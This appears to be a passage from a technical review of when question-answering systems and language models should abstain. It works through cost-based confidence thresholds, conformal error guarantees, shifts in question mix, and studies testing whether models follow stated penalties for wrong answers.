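The evidence on reasoning is also mixed when models have a passage. Muhamed and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 more tokens, but its refusal accuracy improved by less than one point. In DeclineCraft, turning on reasoning without retrieval significantly reduced correct abstentions in eight of 13 models, mostly because they began to deny that the item existed. That result changes if denials count as abstentions. When the models had retrieved passages, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

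Models that answer without reasoning first can also produce a useful signal of answerability and still answer when they should abstain. In the ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the difference between the scores for answering and abstaining distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

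Components that favoured answering tended to act in the models' earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the decision. The models probably mistook some of the 27% for answerable questions, since the signal is far from perfect. But a classifier trained on these components made better decisions, so the models could have avoided at least some of the false answers by using information they already contained.

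## How sure should a system be before it answers, given what errors cost?

A system should answer when answering gains more, on average, than abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention earns nothing. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is above 0 when

p > c/(1 + c),

so the confidence threshold is t = c/(1 + c).

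This is Chow's 1970 rule in different notation. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and ε to a rejection, so a machine should reject an input when its expected loss from answering is above ε. In the version with points, an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + c less. Dividing both losses by 1 + c gives ε = 1/(1 + c), and the two rules agree.

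| Points lost for a wrong answer, c | Threshold t | Average points from answering when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

A developer who forces a system to answer is in effect setting c = 0, which treats a wrong answer as no worse than abstaining. Any chance of being right then justifies answering. At c = 9, one wrong answer cancels nine correct ones.

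The rule only requires the estimated probability to fall on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data.

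Separate thresholds for SQuAD and unfamiliar questions would have helped the model that Kamath and colleagues tested, because at the same probability its answers were much more accurate on SQuAD.

### Two ways to be wrong

For a reader, p is the probability that the passage contains an answer multiplied by the probability that the span is right if it does. If these are 0.7 and 0.9, p is 0.63, and answering is better than abstaining only if c is below 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7. A developer who considered only the span's 0.9 would have the system answer for any c below 9.

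The two kinds of wrong answer may also differ in cost. Let *a* be the probability that the passage holds an answer and *s* the probability that the span is right if it does. Let c_W be the loss from a wrong span on an answerable question, and c_U the loss from answering an unanswerable one. Answering then earns, on average,

a·s − a(1 − s)c_W − (1 − a)c_U.

With a = 0.7 and s = 0.9, this is 0.63 − 0.07c_W − 0.30c_U. If c_W = 1 and c_U = 3, the result is −0.34 and the system should abstain. If c_W = 3 and c_U = 1, the result is 0.12 and the system should answer.

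The SQuAD 2.0 score corresponds to c_W = 0 and c_U = 1, so anyone who tunes the margin τ for F1 accepts those costs, whether or not they suit the application.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* describes a system that answers only if two scores pass separate thresholds, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is correct. The system was limited to answering at most 15% of unanswerable questions and releasing at most 50% of its wrong answers to answerable ones, with 90% confidence that both limits held. The models answered from memory, without a passage.

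For Llama 3.1 8B, the test contained only 16 correct answers. The two thresholds released 12 of them (75%), while a single threshold on answer confidence released 5 (31%). A single score learned from both signals released 13, which suggests that the benefit comes from using both signals rather than from having two thresholds.

### Choosing between models with the same F1

In Sinha and McDonald's radiology test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly equal F1 scores, but Claude gave 17 fewer false answers (18 against 35) and declined 31 more answerable questions (59 against 28). Claude is the better choice if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times (31/17) as harmful as declining an answerable question.

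The paper does not report this ratio. It is calculated here from the paper's error rates, as are the totals in the next table, where each withheld answer counts as 1.

| Cost of a false answer, r | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 63 | 51 | 65 |
| 2 | 95 | 98 | 76 | 84 |
| 5 | 149 | 203 | 151 | 141 |
| 10 | 239 | 378 | 276 | 236 |
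| 20 | 419 | 728 | 526 | 426 |

A developer who could use any of the 13 models would never choose Maverick on these figures, because Claude Opus 5 made fewer errors of both kinds. Opus is the best choice up to r = 3.3, and Gemini 3 Flash is the best from there to r = 13. Above 13, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best, but only because it gave one fewer false answer than Gemini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

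By the same counts, forcing an answer to every question would give 154 false answers and withhold nothing, which beats Opus only if r is below 0.2. Always abstaining would withhold 460 answers, which beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 only if r is above about 22.

These totals leave out wrong spans on answerable questions, and they count every declined answerable question as a loss even if the model would have got it wrong. The break-even point of 1.8 is also uncertain. It would be 3.1 if the true gap between Claude and Maverick were 10 false answers, and 1.2 if the gap were 25.

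The ratio also helps to judge a change to a system. Adding an unanswerable example to the prompt caused about four abstentions on answerable questions for each false answer it prevented, so it is worthwhile only if r is above 4. The consensus gate caused about four such abstentions for every five false answers it prevented, so it is worthwhile if r is above 0.8, ignoring the 12 extra model calls. Sinha and McDonald point out that a prompt's wording sets the balance between abstentions and false answers even if nobody has chosen that balance. They advise setting an explicit target for the false-answer rate and checking it again whenever the prompt changes.

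### What determines the costs

The same error can do more harm in one product than in another. Sinha and McDonald contrast a system that fills in form fields for later review with one that answers a clinician's question about a patient. When the second system abstains, the clinician has to spend time going back to the full report, whereas a false answer gives the clinician a statement that the report does not support.

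If a person checks the output and catches a share k of the errors, the average loss from a wrong answer is about (1 − k)c, plus the time spent checking. With c = 9 and k = 0.8, the loss falls from 9 to 1.8 and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.64. But reviewers may catch fewer errors than a developer assumes.

*CARE* (2026), which tests a safety layer for medical summaries, includes a small experiment in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews. Without help, they highlighted 50.4% of the important omissions. When software pointed out likely omissions, the clinicians and the software together flagged 79.0%, and a review still took about 11 minutes. The second figure includes omissions that the software flagged even if the clinician did nothing about them, and an omission is probably harder to notice than a false statement. Still, a developer should measure k rather than assume that it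 is close to 1.

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on whether the user can read the source. An extractive system can highlight its answer in the passage, so a user can check the surrounding sentence in seconds. A wrong answer does more harm if the software passes it to another program or shows it without the passage.

Finally, it matters what happens after an abstention. If abstaining is worth v points instead of 0, the system should answer when p − c(1 − p) > v, which gives

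t = (c + v)/(1 + c).

The table uses invented values of v with c = 3.

| After an abstention | Value v | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| The user gets nothing and loses nothing | 0 | 0.75 |
| A person supplies the right answer, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| The user searches a long document and gives up, at a cost of 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.63 |

A system therefore has more reason to abstain when a reliable person can take over. This advantage shrinks as more questions arrive, because a long queue delays every answer, and v can turn negative if nobody answers the question in time.

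Medical researchers have built such hand-offs into their designs. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a system scores how well the source supports each sentence of a clinical summary and flags the low-scoring sentences for a clinician. This study and *CARE* tested research systems on existing records and dialogues, so their figures do not measure the consequences of errors in a working hospital, let alone in legal research or customer service.

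### Targets and caps

Choosing a value for c is hard when the two costs are in different units, such as harm to a patient and minutes of a doctor's time. A developer can instead set a maximum error rate for the released answers and answer as many questions as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system ranks inputs by expected error cost and answers those below a cutoff, breaking ties at random if necessary.

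Any target error rate implies a penalty for wrong answers. If a developer asks for a very low error rate and the confidence threshold comes out at 0.95, the system behaves as if c, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one, were 0.95/0.05 = 19. The target is too strict if nobody would defend the claim that one error cancels 19 correct answers.

To meet a target false-answer rate, a developer needs labelled unanswerable questions. The developer ranks them by the reader's score and picks a threshold that lets through no more than the target share. With few questions, the threshold has to be much stricter than the target. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, one model answered 1 of 28 unanswerable questions, or 3.6%, but still missed the 15% limit because the upper confidence bound on its true rate was 16%.

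The opposite approach is to limit how many correct answers the system withholds, which requires only answerable questions. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, tried this on multiple-choice questions about images, some of which had no valid option. A classifier scored each question, and if the score was too low, the system replaced the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang chose the threshold on a separate set of questions, so that the correct answers lost there were at most a set percentage of the answerable questions.

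| Threshold | Correct answers lost (5,626 answerable questions) | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0 | 54.6% |
| Cap of 0% | 0 | 61.9% |
| Cap of 0.25% | 5 | 71.8% |
| Cap of 0.5% | 8 | 74.1% |
| Cap of 1% | 70 | 82.9% |
| Classifier's default | 298 | 92.2% |

The cap applies to the questions used to choose the threshold and may not hold exactly on new ones. With a cap of 1%, the system lost 1.24%.

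Whether the default threshold in this table is wasteful depends on how harmful each kind of error is and what share of the questions are unanswerable. Compared with the 0.5% cap, the default lost 290 more correct answers but avoided about 915 more false ones, so it would be the better choice here if the two errors were equally harmful. Nearly half of these questions were unanswerable, however. If only 5% were, the default would lose about 49 more correct answers per 1,000 questions to avoid about 9 false ones. A cap makes most sense when unanswerable questions are rare, or when users already rely on the system's answers.

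### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods set the threshold from labelled calibration questions in a way that guarantees a limit on errors, however good or bad the confidence score is. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, count a loss of 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. If a threshold releases W wrong answers to n calibration questions, they choose the lowest threshold for which

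(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α.

The ten invented answers used earlier to illustrate coverage and risk can serve as the calibration set. With α = 30%, W can be at most 2, so the system would release the eight most confident answers, two of which are wrong. The 1 added to W allows for the chance that the next answer is wrong. Because of it, ten questions cannot support a target below 1/11, or about 9%. With 999 questions, the lowest possible target is 0.1%.

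This guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe stricter versions that hold with high probability for the set actually used.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 10% limit, even though its answers are as likely to be wrong as right. A system that always abstains meets any limit, so, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes, the guarantee does not ensure that a system is useful.

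Users care more about the error rate among the answers they receive, but that rate is harder to control. The standard proof requires that the average loss never increase as the threshold rises. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), the error rate among answers does not meet this condition, because it can fall as well as rise when the system releases more answers, as it did in the ten-answer example.

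One solution is to set an upper bound on this error rate, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for classifying photographs. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to language models.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, fix the share of questions answered and calculate how accurate the answers should be. Apart from small corrections for the size of the calibration set, their lower bound is

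accuracy of released answers ≥ (accuracy on all questions × share of correct answers kept) / share of questions answered.

If a model is right on 60% of questions and the system answers 70% of them while keeping 90% of the correct answers, at least 0.6 × 0.9/0.7 = 77% of the released answers should be correct. This bound is less reliable when there are few calibration questions, because it treats the accuracy measured on them as exact. Across six datasets, the method's released answers were 75.0% accurate on average.

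All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. In practice, new questions have to come from the same source as the calibration questions, and the model has to stay the same. Zhang adds that a change to the prompt or the answer format also requires a new calibration.

### When the questions change

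Chow's threshold t depends only on costs, so a change in the mix of questions leaves t the same but changes how likely an answer is to be correct at a given score. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.7 that the passage holds an answer, which is accurate when half the questions are unanswerable. If 90% are unanswerable, the odds fall by a factor of nine, from 2.33 to 0.26, and the probability drops to about 0.21. If the span has a 0.9 chance of being right when an answer exists, p falls from 0.63 to 0.19, and answering is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.23. A developer must either correct the probabilities or raise the threshold on the uncorrected score.

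In the radiology test, a quarter of the questions were unanswerable, and about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were false answers to those questions. If 90% of the questions were unanswerable and both of its error rates stayed the same, that share would be about 55%. The proportion of unanswerable questions can also change which model is the better choice. Claude starts to outperform Maverick at r = 1.8 in the test, but it would do so at 5.5 if a tenth of the questions were unanswerable and at 0.6 if half were.

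A limit on the false-answer rate or on withheld answers still holds after such a change in the mix of questions, because each concerns only one kind of question. A limit on the error rate among the answers may no longer hold, because that rate depends on the mix. Any of these limits may fail if the questions become harder.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, for example, a Qwen3-14B model answered trivia questions from memory, and a second model, trained and calibrated on TriviaQA, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The system released only the answers whose estimated probability was above a threshold t, so more than a fraction t of the released answers should have been correct.

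| Threshold t | Accuracy of released answers, TriviaQA | Accuracy of released answers, Natural Questions | Share of Natural Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 83.8% | 54.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.85 | 88.7% | 66.2% | 4.3% |

On Natural Questions, accuracy fell well short of both thresholds, and the system scored slightly worse than it would have by never answering. Exact match caused some of the shortfall by marking some valid answers wrong. After a person reviewed a sample of the answers, the score was too close to zero to tell whether answering had helped or hurt. The confidence scores still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.79), so new thresholds chosen on a few hundred labelled questions might have fixed much of the problem.

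A change in the text can be just as harmful and harder to notice. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tests a language model that works out the order of events in clinical notes and abstains when the evidence is weak. When the researchers removed the evidence completely, coverage fell from 75.6% to 27.7%, as it should. When they left indirect hints in the notes, coverage rose slightly, from 65.1% to 68.8%, but accuracy on the answered notes fell from 85.1% to 38.4%. Someone monitoring only the abstention rate would have missed this drop in accuracy. Answering those notes was worthwhile for any c below 5.7 before the change, but only for c below 0.6 afterwards.

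### The cost of abstaining too often

Setting the threshold too high lowers the system's score. Developers may do so for safety, since a withheld correct answer usually goes unnoticed, unlike a false one. Suppose c is 3, so the right threshold is 0.75, but a developer chooses 0.9. For every 100 questions with p = 0.85, the system withholds 85 correct answers to prevent 15 wrong ones. Answering would have earned 85 − 3 × 15 = 40 points, and abstaining earns none.

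Preventing each further error also tends to require withholding more correct answers than the last. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator answered 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy and 29.4% at 90%. Per 100 questions, the stricter setting prevents about 8 wrong answers and withholds about 18 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if c is above 2.2.

Withholding a whole output can be especially wasteful when only part of it is doubtful. *CARE* compares two ways of meeting the same limit on the risk that a medical summary contains an unsupported statement. Rules that rejected entire summaries discarded 28% to 84% of them, including many with no unsupported statements. Rules that flagged individual sentences marked 8% to 24% of them and kept every summary.

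An extractive reader could show a doubtful span in its passage with a warning, instead of returning no answer. Users who check the passage can then keep correct answers that a strict threshold would have withheld. But if users trust the span without checking, a wrong one does as much harm as any other wrong answer, and the developer should apply the ordinary threshold.

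## Do models abstain correctly when told how wrong answers are penalised?

A developer who knows how heavily to penalise a wrong answer can state the penalty in a language model's prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. Most tests of this approach use models that answer factual questions from memory, without a passage. The abstention and error rates in these tests may not apply to extractive readers, which have to judge whether a passage contains the answer rather than whether they know it. The same calculation turns a penalty into an abstention threshold for both kinds of model, and either kind can abstain often without abstaining at the right threshold.

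An extractive reader such as BERT cannot take instructions, so stating a penalty is an option only when a language model does the reading.

### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that language models keep stating falsehoods partly because evaluations reward guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing can raise a score but not lower it. SQuAD 2.0 is an exception, since it rewards abstaining on unanswerable questions. Of ten influential benchmarks the team examined, one gave a little credit for "I don't know" and the other nine gave none.

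The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical models that are identical except that, when unsure, one abstains and the other guesses. The guessing model gets the higher accuracy, although it is the only one that gives false answers.

A post about OpenAI's preprint *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

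| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses c points, then per 100 questions gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26c and o4-mini scores 24 − 75c. gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore ahead when c exceeds about 0.04. It still gave more wrong answers than correct ones, and a program that always abstained would beat it at any c above 0.85.

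Kalai and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess whenever it was unsure. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so most of the abstentions had been justified.

These comparisons show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not that training for accuracy makes models guess. An early experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested this by training Qwen3-14B with two rewards, one that counted only correct answers and one that also penalised mistakes. The researchers then scored both versions with penalties for mistakes, on a scale where always abstaining earns 0. On TriviaQA, the version trained for accuracy alone scored −0.13 and the version trained with penalties scored +0.03. On Natural Questions, they scored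 −0.35 and −0.04 respectively.

### Four leading models with a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above t. This is Chow's rule again, with t = 0.75 equivalent to a penalty of c = 3.

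They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They also tried a consistency check, in which each model answers twice and the system abstains if that model judges its answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

| Score with c = 1 | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Not stated, with check | Stated, with check |
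|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models how wrong answers are penalised helped all four. The consistency check, used without mentioning the penalty, helped Grok and Claude about as much and helped Gemini and GPT-5 more.

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61 and GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42 because it withheld some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that such drops discourage developers from adopting these methods, and that open rubrics remove the obstacle. With the scoring rule stated, the check raised scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, it chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is weak evidence about the original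 check.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the check, so always abstaining would have been better. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers were correct, even though the models were instructed to answer only when they were more than 75% confident.

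The researchers ran the models at default settings and did not design the test to rank them. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess in ordinary use.

### Replies to the proposal

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports scoring that accounts for abstention but recommends that benchmarks report abstention rates separately for different classes of problem. Some questions are unanswerable for any model, such as the current time in a particular town when the model has no tools to look it up. Others can be answered, but not by the model being tested, and how to score abstention on those remains an open problem. Extractive question answering benchmarks are easier to label, because whether a passage states an answer does not depend on the model.

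Another dispute is whether abstention could eliminate false answers. OpenAI's post says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers proofs that they are inevitable. One uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop. But this proof lets the model output only yes or no, which is forced answering. A more general proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Neither proof refutes OpenAI's claim, though a model that abstained on everything it might get wrong could be of little use.

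### A high abstention rate without a working threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models follow the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The main test used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon stated the rule at several thresholds, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

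| Average abstention rate | No rule stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, whereas the rule requires it to increase.

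The 91% abstention rate alone does not show that the models were following a strict rule, because a model that abstained on a random 91% of questions would have the same rate. To follow the rule, a model needs the option to abstain, which the extra line provides, but it also needs a usable estimate of its chance of being correct and must compare that estimate with t, and the extra line provides neither of these.

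The models also withheld many answers worth giving. At t = 0.5, with the line, they answered 7% of the questions and were right on 82% of those. Moon then had a program decide when to answer, based on the models' judgements of their own answers, after correcting those judgements with labelled examples. The program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of them were correct, well above the required 50%.

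Raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 points in four other models that Moon tested, even though they abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line and so had room to rise. A lack of room could still explain the flat rates at 93%.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same should not decline the question at t = 0.5 but answer it at t = 0.9. Without the extra line, models broke this requirement at least once across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40.1%. Moon notes that stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence, so some of these cases may not be errors in applying the rule.

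To distinguish poor probability estimates from a failure to use them, Moon showed the models their own answers and told them the probability that each was correct. At 80%, for example, a model should give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Some also relied on their own estimate of whether the answer was correct, which makes the test less clear for those models.

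Two larger models were better at comparing two given numbers, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31 on this test. But this ability was evidently not enough to make them adjust to the threshold when they had to judge their own answers. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

Changing the wording affected abstention more than changing the threshold. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Permission to abstain without a stated threshold produced an abstention rate of 55%.

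### Do larger models respond to the stakes?

The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested were much larger than Moon's, and they did abstain more at higher thresholds. Other studies also find that large models adjust how often they abstain, but seldom by the right amount.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave models questions with four options and told them the points for correct and wrong answers. When a correct answer earns 4 and a wrong one loses 1, even a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, so a model should never refuse if refusing earns nothing. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 8, it should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. According to Moon, the leading models in that study refused more as the penalty grew but did not maximise their scores. They did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating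 the expected score.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But the model gave its own confidence too much weight, so one extra point of confidence offset about 1.8 points of threshold. Moon adds that the model abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0 to 100 and found that models mostly kept answering even when penalties were high. Their reported confidence was still informative, and a separate rule that used it to withhold answers would have avoided large losses.

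The clearest evidence for stating payoffs comes from *I-CALM* (2026), whose prompt also asks for the model's confidence and encourages truthful answers. Removing the payoffs from this prompt raised the share of questions answered from 56% to 76% and the error rate among those answers from 36% to 43%. Per 100 questions, stating the payoffs therefore prevented about 12 wrong answers and withheld about 8 correct ones, a trade-off that is worthwhile if c is above roughly 0.6. Moon reports that the models in that study responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

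*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. It told them that a correct answer would earn 4 points and a wrong one would lose 0.5, 1 or 2. Moon reports that telling the models to abstain changed their behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

### Setting the threshold outside the model

A program, rather than the model, can apply the threshold t, as in selective prediction. Raising t then never increases the number of questions answered, just as raising the margin τ never does for an extractive reader.

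*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two ways of estimating whether the same answers from Qwen3-14B are correct. The simpler one, a filter, uses the probability the original model assigns to its answer being true. The other, a selector, is a version of Qwen3-14B trained on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong. The researchers calibrated both on the same 500 TriviaQA questions and tested them on 2,000 others.

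| TriviaQA | Questions answered, filter | Errors among answers, filter | Questions answered, selector | Errors among answers, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| t = 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Both thresholds | 20.2% | 23.0% | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions overall than the filter and made fewer errors. Nearly all of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the filter released only two answers. At t = 0.65, the selector and the filter answered about equally often, but the selector had a lower error rate.

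Fitting the simpler filter to the same 8,000 labels did not improve it, because the fitting only rescaled its scores. The selector learned to rank the answers better, which raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

On Natural Questions, without new calibration, the selector still did better than the filter (−0.012 points per question against −0.031), but both scored below 0, the score for always abstaining.

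Moon found a similar problem when an external threshold calibrated on TriviaQA was applied to PopQA, another set of factual questions. At t = 0.75, the threshold led to answers on 29% of the questions and a score below that of always abstaining. A threshold calibrated on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but at t = 0.5 it still beat the "I abstain" line.

Extractive readers have the same difficulty. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), the no-answer margin of a reader trained on SQuAD separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.86 on SQuAD but only 0.70 on MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries. A model trained on MS MARCO to judge the relevance of passages had an AUROC of 0.83 on MS MARCO but 0.63 on SQuAD.

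### Training the model to follow a penalty

The selector study also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself. The reward was 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Qwen3-14B had scored −0.141 on TriviaQA when the prompt only stated the threshold. The four trained versions averaged between −0.027 and +0.009, so training did reduce guessing that lost points. But the best of them still scored lower than the simple filter (+0.024) and the selector (+0.042).

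The researchers tried three changes to the training, including making the reward depend on the stated threshold. Each raised the average score, but the results varied between training runs and the gains could have been due to chance.

One obstacle lies in how the training compares responses. The model produces eight responses to a question, and the method compares each one's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose three responses are correct and five are wrong. For a correct response, the difference is

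(1 − t) − [2(1 − t) − 5t]/7 = 5/7.

The threshold t cancels out. It also cancels out for a wrong response, where the difference is −3/7. The penalty therefore affects this comparison only when at least one of the eight responses is an abstention.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples that showed when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Another version, trained at four thresholds, correctly became more selective as the threshold rose, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. However, asking this version to reply in a few words raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

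The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At t = 0.75, a threshold not used in training, the model's score rose from −0.054 to +0.088. Always abstaining would score 0. Moon trained this model only once, so the difference between the two models is uncertain.

Training can also succeed without a variable penalty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Always abstaining would earn the full reward, but another part of the training discouraged large changes from the original model. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B was correct on 40.2% of the questions it answered, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the share rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

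*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) argues, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that training a passage-reading model only on questions with answers never penalises it for answering without support. The study trained models on several versions of each question, with passages that supported an answer, conflicted with one another or gave no support. Across four datasets and three model families, the trained models abstained when the search had missed the answer, with no measurable loss of accuracy on supported questions. The study leaves open whether this works for passages that are relevant but insufficient, which are closer to those paired with unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.
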